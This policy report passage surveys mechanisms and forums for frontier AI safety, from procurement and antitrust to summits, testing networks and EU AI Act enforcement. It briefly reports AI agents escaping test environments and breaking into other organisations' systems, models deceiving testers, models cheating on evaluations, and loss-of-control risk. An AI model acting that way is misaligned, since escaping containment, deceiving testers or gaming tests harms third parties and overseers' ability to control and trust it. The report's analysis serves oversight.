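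AI developers could build a similar pool, though it would be harder to run because they compete for the same customers. Nuclear plant operators mostly serve separate regions, so they have little to lose by showing an inspector from another company how they work.

### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy from developers that don't meet its conditions. The United States already does this for cloud computing, where a service must pass a federal security review before agencies may use it. OpenAI's proposed procurement gate would extend the idea to frontier models. Purchasing conditions don't require a new offence or a court case, and the buyer can define "tested" in the contract.

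Federal contracts are small compared with the rest of the AI market. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and two of those companies have since reached valuations above $1 trillion. A common argument is that the contracts still affect sales beyond their own value, because banks and hospitals tend to copy federal requirements.

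More seriously, a buyer can use the same leverage to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If Congress set the purchasing conditions by statute, officials would have less freedom to use them this way, but the conditions would be harder to update as models change.

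### Classified threat information

Governments can also offer companies information they can't buy. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that safety institutes have national security information that developers lack. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic could hardly have designed it alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

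The government can use information to reward testing only by withholding it from companies that don't test, but those companies' models most need the protection. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve closer cooperation, such as joint work on filters, for those that submit their models for testing.

A company that delays a model because of a classified finding may be unable to tell its customers why. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose that a small, security-cleared group inside the intelligence services help outside testers design better tests, but not write the tests itself. They also want three levels of disclosure from the first day: ratings for the public, detailed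 findings for the developer and classified details for the government. Without these levels, they expect officials to classify more and more.

### Antitrust clearance for safety cooperation

A and B could solve the two-company game by agreeing that both will test. Competition law makes such an agreement risky, because two rivals that jointly delay their products may look like a cartel restricting supply. Less drastic cooperation raises the same concern. Felstead lists several forms, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of near misses, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause at a certain threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

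American companies used to have official guidance on working with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew it at the end of its term because it no longer reliably described how the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission judged such cases. The two agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat.

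The clearest evidence that legal uncertainty matters comes from efforts to detect distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information for this purpose through the Frontier Model Forum, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. Felstead accepts that fears of prosecution may be exaggerated but argues that they still deter cooperation. That is plausible, although these three companies did share information, and a company that never wanted to share could use legal doubt as an excuse.

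In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) proposed a safe harbour from antitrust law, with a matching bill in the House. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), companies could share information and help one another against defined security risks, such as an adversary stealing, distilling or weaponising American models. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof.

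These conditions reasonably address the fear that companies would use safety as a cover for collusion. Congress passed a similar measure in 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, though political objections have held up its long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

The Schiff–Banks bill would probably not protect the agreement the game requires. It covers risks from foreign adversaries, and companies would remain liable for coordinating on anything else. Two developers that agreed to test for another month because their own models had started to deceive testers would therefore risk being held liable. The bill's sponsors chose a problem on which national security and the companies' commercial interests already coincide, which makes the bill easier to pass but less useful against a race between developers.

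### Licensed private regulators

Under this model, the government sets the goals and licenses private bodies to check whether developers meet them. These bodies design tests, hire specialists and compete for developers' business. The bipartisan Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, draws on a version called the independent verification organisation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by one of the model's inventors, reports that bills, studies and pilot schemes are also under way in states from California to Connecticut.

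Private verifiers are attractive because they can pay market salaries and rewrite a test in a week, but developers may choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Europe has long used private certifiers for medical devices. One of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud when they visited the factory in 2010. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

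Supporters can reply that licensing gives the state power over verifiers that it never had over the rating agencies before 2008. After the PIP scandal, the European Union tightened its supervision of certifiers and required them to make unannounced visits. The state could also assign a verifier to each developer. This would remove the verifier's incentive to please the developer, but also some of the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. In either case, the state needs enough experts of its own to recognise a bad verifier, so the model reduces the shortage of government specialists but does not end it.

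### The threat of law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules imposed by government. In December 1993 American senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to legislate. The industry set up a ratings board the following year. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers into shops to buy games rated for adults, and only 13% succeeded.

Something similar may have happened in AI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had twice forced the administration into "improvised regulation", first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis now broadly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release. The timing fits the theory but does not prove it, because the models had also become more dangerous and the three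 may have changed their minds for that reason.

The threat of regulation influences companies only while they believe it. President Trump has called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes", and Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. The more credible threat comes from the states. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California published proposals in November 2026 that include independent monitors for AI laboratories.

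Companies can try to remove the threat by asking for a federal law. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would put the main provisions of state safety laws into federal law and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Sparing developers several sets of rules is a reasonable aim, but no state could step in if Congress later did nothing for ten years. Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would instead set a federal floor, which normally leaves states free to demand more.

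### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and licenses them. FINRA's members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

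The idea gained momentum in July 2026 with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay by Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The essay proposed a federally overseen body, paid for mostly by the industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal and that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. The administration considered a similar regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

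*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted government oversight but decided to proceed without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors.

OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Unnamed people told The Information that the body would have no government oversight and that the hope was to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). As of the last public account, in late September, the body was still at the planning stage and had no chief executive.

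| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | No law requires it |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
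| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |

FINRA gets its force from the law. A firm it expels can no longer sell securities to the public, whereas a developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models. In the two-company game, the authority would add little to the size of the penalty, but it could make a penalty more likely. If it published a good definition of "tested", legislators and customers could write that definition into statutes and contracts, and a breach would be easier to prove.

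The authority would also leave some competitors outside. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea. If Meta stays out and ships early while the others test, it gets the payoff of 4.

Smaller companies object for the opposite reason, because they fear the rules will bind them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Hassabis's version would partly address this concern by exempting models below the frontier.

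Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part but can't replace public oversight. Under a proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. The proposal would also tie each company's funding to access to its models over several years, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. This is a better design than a body that three competitors control, but it needs neutral funding, which nobody has offered so far.

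Adding government oversight later could create a legal problem, since American courts limit how much public power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on the question by the law professor Kevin Frazier. A purely private authority mostly avoids the constitutional problem because it uses no public power. But it lacks the antitrust protection that SEC supervision generally gives FINRA, and a joint slowdown, the most valuable thing it could organise, is also the most likely to bring a lawsuit.

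### Why preparation for failure is underfunded

Most of these mechanisms reward prevention. Preparing for prevention to fail means agreeing who will warn whom, keeping staff on call and holding drills. Suppose one developer could build a warning system at a cost of 10 units, and it would save 40 organisations, including itself, 1 unit each. The total benefit would be four times the cost, but the developer would get back only 1 of its 10 units, so it wouldn't build the system. The other 39 organisations have the same reason to wait for somebody else to build it.

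Companies benefit more directly from speed and market share than from resilience, which benefits everyone. Mengesha argues that this is why frontier developers' safety policies concentrate on testing models and restricting their release, with little on coordinating with others in a crisis. Resilience also has a recurring cost, because a warning system soon stops giving useful warnings if nobody maintains it.

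Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could prevent a simulated climate disaster by jointly contributing enough money. When players did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Developers also do not know what level of capability is dangerous, which suggests that an agreed threshold could help them cooperate even if it were somewhat wrong.

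Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for a set of scenarios. A cloud company might state what evidence would make it cut off a model that had copied itself onto the company's servers, and how quickly it would act. Participants with good plans could receive lighter regulation, public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

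A registry seems useful even with few members. Mengesha argues that even a few organisations benefit from knowing one another's plans, and that lasting international arrangements have often started small. Mengesha's reply to the lack of enforcement, that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later, is less convincing. Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans that they can't or won't carry out, and a registry full of such plans could give everyone false confidence. The bond would help, but somebody would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and a developer with money at stake would dispute any vague wording in it.

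The argument is based on economic theory and comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemics, and includes no figures for what developers spend. It probably applies more to shared arrangements than to a developer's own emergency team, since the developer is the first to suffer when customers and prosecutors assign blame.

### Whether investors still have influence

Investors could offer careful developers cheaper capital or refuse to fund careless ones. People disagree about whether investors still have that power over the leading companies.

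The argument that public and private incentives can be aligned starts with the cost of frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous amounts of outside money to pay for computing. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and staff pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A listed company has to disclose its material risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them, so Anthropic now has a stronger financial reason not to make false claims about safety.

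Investors may have little influence over the leading AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together control a majority at its parent company. Both companies can fund much of their AI work from their own profits. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic created a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose most of its directors. Any single investor's threat to sell is also weaker because others are eager to buy the shares.

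This disagreement is partly about what "influence" means. Investors can't easily replace the people in charge at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google. They can still withhold money from OpenAI and Anthropic, which matters if they act together, but they can't do this very effectively at Meta and Google.

Influential investors might not want longer testing. An investor who owns shares in only one developer gains when that developer ships first, and the investors who helped to restore Altman overruled a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to their returns. Large pension and index funds have more reason to favor caution. They own shares in all the listed developers, so they gain nothing when a race moves customers from one to another, and they also own shares in the banks, insurers and hospital companies that a serious AI accident would damage.

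## Forums convened by governments

Investors, insurers and courts can reward a developer for testing its models only after someone has decided what counts as testing. Governments have convened four kinds of forum that might do this. Summits produce declarations, networks of institutes run joint tests, consortia write technical guidance, and drafting processes write rules. These forums differ in how far they settle which term to use, what it means, how to measure it and what consequences follow from it.

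| Forum | Main example | Label | Definition | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Bletchley to New Delhi | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Network of institutes | The international network | Yes | For testing terms | Partly | No |
| Consortium | The one run by NIST, the US standards agency | Yes | Often | Partly | No |
| Drafting process | The EU code of practice | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes, through the AI Act |

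The last column depends on whether a law already exists. Experts drafted the European code to explain duties in the AI Act, so a developer that ignores the code still has to satisfy a regulator. Delegates at a summit have no such law to rely on.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union in November 2023. It was mainly about "frontier" AI, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories warned that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has probably been the most useful product of the summit series.

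The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to agreeing on a way to measure risk. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign their statement. Governments did not agree on any thresholds at the next summit and have not done so since, although the companies at Seoul promised to set their own.

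France renamed the event the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and shifted the declaration's focus to inclusion and sustainability. About 60 countries signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned against heavy regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

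*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy research institute IAPS, notes that the summit's New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI. The companies' new promises, which covered data on how people use AI and tests in more languages, were also milder than those from Seoul.

| Summit | Who signed the declaration | Frontier AI in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A warning of possible catastrophe |
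| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement | A plan for risk thresholds, in the ministers' statement |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | Little |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | None |

The number of signatories roughly tripled as the wording on frontier risk disappeared. Vaguer wording probably explains part of the increase, since the United States returned to sign a text that committed it to nothing. But each host also chose the agenda. India had good reasons to focus on something other than frontier risk, because it has no company at the frontier and many people who could benefit from cheap medical or farming software.

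"Sovereignty" was the most popular word at the New Delhi summit. According to IAPS, India meant building its own AI, France meant independence from a few powerful companies, and the United States meant that countries should run American chips and models under local control. A glossary would be little help because each delegation had a commercial reason to keep its own definition. American firms would sell more under the American definition than under the Indian one. The American delegation also rejected global governance of AI outright. Switzerland is due to host the next summit.

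### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, alongside companies, civil society and academics. A co-chair of a discussion on the second day said 170 countries were present.

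More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has very few data centres can understand what a safety researcher means by "risk" and still consider getting more data centres a higher priority.

A separate scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report at the meeting. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, avoided policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. One co-chair said this leaves the Dialogue to supply the direction.

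Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal on vocabulary. Its representative was speaking in a session on interoperability, which means getting different countries' rules to work together without making them identical. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, records the argument: "The world does not need more AI principles", but a common way to prove that people are applying them. Costa Rica wants governments to make progress on five things before the next session:

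- shared terminology;
- comparable risk classifications;
- consistent documentation;
- incident reports that work across borders;
- methods for evaluating models in many languages.

Later, countries would recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates. A health ministry could then rely on tests done abroad when buying a diagnostic system. This would be much more valuable than the glossary because countries would be agreeing on what follows from a test result.

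Risk classes can be comparable without being identical. South Korea's AI law, for example, has a "high-impact" category that includes systems used in hiring, much like the European "high-risk" category. Officials could publish a table showing that a recruitment tool falls into both categories and listing the duties attached to each. The tool's developer would still have to meet both sets of duties but could look them up quickly.

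A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company with customers worldwide, told the session that the firm had tried and failed to build an AI tool to map rules onto one another. The speaker said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. The broad intention is the same, but an engineer has to do different work for each. The speaker concluded that a shared taxonomy would not be enough, and that somebody would have to match the rules control by control.

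A Japanese government adviser was more optimistic. Japan has been comparing the G7's voluntary code for AI developers with the guidance of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and has found far more in common than in conflict. Both speakers could easily be right, because texts agree less as they get more specific. Japan was comparing broadly worded voluntary frameworks, while Infosys was comparing detailed requirements that its staff have to meet.

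The Dialogue has no power to adopt Costa Rica's list. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years. Meanwhile, China is building a rival forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai in July, so a government that dislikes one forum's definitions may soon be able to turn to another.

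### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from rival countries and companies found it easier to agree on what still needs research. In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from leading American developers and Chinese universities. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are running. Under risk assessment, for example, it calls for more precise and repeatable ways to measure dangerous capabilities.

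Its most practical idea is "areas of mutual interest", where competitors all gain from sharing research. Aircraft makers share what they learn about crashes for this reason. A method for checking whether someone has tampered with a model would be a natural candidate for sharing, since it would help every developer without giving any of them a better product.

The consensus has no budget and imposes no obligations, which is partly why Chinese and American researchers could both support it. It covers only technical research, so it does not address how much risk is acceptable. Singapore planned another scientific exchange to update the priorities, according to IAPS.

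### The international network of institutes

The international network that governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024 has ten members, all state-backed testing bodies. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

The members' main joint activity has been to run the same tests in different countries and see whether they get the same answers.

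| Exercise | Led by | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | Britain, Singapore, Japan | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

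The pilot exercise showed that small differences in method could change a model's score. This matters because two governments that both say they "evaluated" a model may have run tests that can't be compared.

In the more ambitious language exercise, testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge did not always agree with the humans. Developers that test only in English therefore can't assume that their safeguards work as well in other languages, and institutes that rely on an AI judge may not notice when the safeguards are weaker.

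In the third exercise, the members were more interested in how to test agents than in how any particular agent scored. AISI describes the aim as refining best practice and lists nine participants, not including the United States. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' account of the language exercise, does not list the American institute as a participant either.

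The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain coordinates it, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name is a fair description of the joint tests. It also suits a US administration that dislikes the word "safety" but still wants to influence how others measure American models. NIST (2026) said the American institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

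#### What the members have agreed

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark, and it explains how to choose a test, run it, keep records and look for signs that a model has cheated.

Evaluators usually adjust their prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. If they make these adjustments using the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the settings on roughly 70–80% of the questions, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the final score.

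This makes the final score less precise. With a benchmark of 100 questions, an evaluator might have 24 left for the final score. If the model gets 12 of those right, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 69%, compared with about 40% to 60% if it had got 50 right out of 100. According to the paper, the number of questions in a set matters more than the percentages.

The document also has a glossary, which sensibly accommodates rival meanings without making anyone give up a preferred word. It defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. A footnote adds that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Likewise, "capability elicitation" is the network's name for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". An evaluator who reads that a developer ran "three evaluations" can now at least ask whether this means three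 sets of questions or three rounds of testing.

However, the guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for severe risks: red teaming, tests of agents, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. A separate paper by France's institute goes a little further. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it as advising evaluators with limited resources to first work out which results would change somebody's next step.

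Companies are not members of the network, but industry representatives joined its discussions in San Diego in December 2025, and companies and civil society groups attended its Seoul meeting in 2026. For the early joint tests, the institutes chose models that anyone could download, so they did not need developers' permission. This choice made the tests possible, but the results provide little information about the strongest closed models.

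### The NIST consortium

The US Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including universities, banks, non-profits and the leading American AI developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it, and each member signed a research agreement with the agency. In return for contributing expertise, members could work with government scientists on guidance about risk management, capability tests, red teaming, security and labelling AI-generated content.

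The arrangement gave a small agency access to engineers it could never have hired. It also involved companies early in writing guidance that others might later use to judge them. NIST guidance is voluntary, but it can gain legal force when others cite it, as Ohio's data-breach law does.

The consortium continued under the new president, but its purpose changed. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". By July 2025 the White House was calling the group the NIST AI Consortium, and in its AI Action Plan it told the Commerce Department to convene the group to develop new ways of measuring AI.

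More recent American guidance has gone through open consultation. NIST published its draft advice on automated benchmark tests for public comment, and the international network then built on it. Anyone can comment, whereas the consortium accepted only organisations that signed its agreement. But a company with policy staff can answer a long technical consultation more easily than a small charity can.

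### How experts drafted the EU code

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the writing of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The experts chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants sent written comments and the chairs decided what to change. In their opening statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs asked for comments by 30 March, less than three weeks after publication. Despite the tight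 schedule, the final version missed its May deadline and came out on 10 July 2025.

Participants had no veto over the wording, unlike delegations at a summit, so the chairs could keep a precise definition that some of them disliked. Those who objected could refuse to sign.

The sharpest argument was over which risks count as systemic. Developers must run tests for every risk on the main list, so the argument was about money and effort as well as the definition.

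| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on people | "Persuasion and manipulation" | "Harmful manipulation", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers |
| AI that automates AI research | A separate risk | Part of "loss of control" |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Not on the main list, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

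The change to the first row made the term easier to apply, because persuasion is legal and common. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of extra risks that developers could choose to consider, which angered rights groups. In the final code, developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society when they draw up their own lists, but each decides whether such a risk is systemic for its model. Four risks remain compulsory for all developers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

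Drafting made "loss of control" concrete enough for testers to at least begin working with it. The final code defines it as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A tester can, for example, tell a model to stop and check whether it does.

Measurement is only partly settled, and developers still choose most of the tests. The code requires tests to be valid and reproducible, which NAAIMES also notes. A score should reflect the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, it should hold in real conditions, and others should be able to reproduce it. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

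### Who signed the code and who refused

Signing is voluntary, and the code adds no legal duties to those in the Act, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. As an incentive, the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that the chapter covers, and has to demonstrate compliance another way.

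Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the code by 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. The companies that dropped off were small, and a few others have joined. No Chinese developer is on the list, although several offer models that Europeans can use.

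Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The objection has some force, because the Act is general enough that a company could reasonably read less into it than the chairs did, and a signatory accepts their reading in practice. Meta must still obey the Act, though, and now has to persuade the Commission's AI Office that it complies without the help of an agreed text.

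xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other parts harmful to innovation. This looks like a disagreement about interests, because a developer that trains on vast amounts of text and images has a lot to lose from strict copyright rules, however clearly somebody words them. Dividing the code into chapters let xAI accept the part it could live with. A single text might have lost it altogether.

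The AI Office also chairs a taskforce where it meets with signatories so that they apply the code consistently. There they can settle what a phrase means after signatories have signed the code, which no AI summit has given them a forum to do.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who has represented developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office was very cooperative before August but now expects companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the code or to be complying in another way. The office also opened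 channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The office faced a harder case after the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents about how this happened, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission's 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions.

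Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December or January. But a spokesperson for the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the office had announced no formal investigation of either company over the incidents and no fine.

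Some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the Act, because it doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

There are decent arguments on both sides about whether the exemption applies. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in a simulated environment. The Commission may do better to argue that a developer with models already on the European market has to manage those models' risks throughout their life, including in its own tests. That argument would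 depend on which models were involved and when they went on sale.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to use every power in the AI Act, including fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to get better at verifying what developers declare about themselves. The second request is more urgent because the AI Office has few people to check the claims of every frontier developer that sells in Europe. Before these powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

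## Forums convened by companies and non-profits

Companies and non-profits run their own forums, often in the same city and week as an official summit. They can't enforce their decisions, but they can arrange conversations that governments find awkward to host.

Some of these conversations need confidentiality. An official who hears a developer admit to a safety failure may have a duty to act on it, and a journalist may obtain the official's notes under a freedom of information law. Most developers will say more in a private meeting with a few engineers from other companies.

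Private conveners can also organize meetings faster. The UN's Global Dialogue doesn't meet again until May 2027, ten months after its first session, while a non-profit can hold a meeting as soon as it has a sponsor, a venue and a guest list. A private host can also invite rivals without negotiating who represents whom. China does not belong to the international network of safety institutes, but in September 2025 a senior executive of the Chinese cloud company UCloud shared a panel with the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are all American.

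Private forums lack authority. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, told one of these meetings that even the best standards and laws are only "strong on paper" without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Deo was talking about governments, but private hosts have even less enforcement power.

### AI Safety Connect

AI Safety Connect (AISC) is a series of invitation-only meetings held alongside the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. Its founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, had earlier co-founded The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. They wanted a place where non-profits, laboratories, governments and investors could talk to one another, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. Hodes thinks a yearly summit is too slow for the subject, so AISC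 plans to meet at least twice a year, DQ Channels reports.

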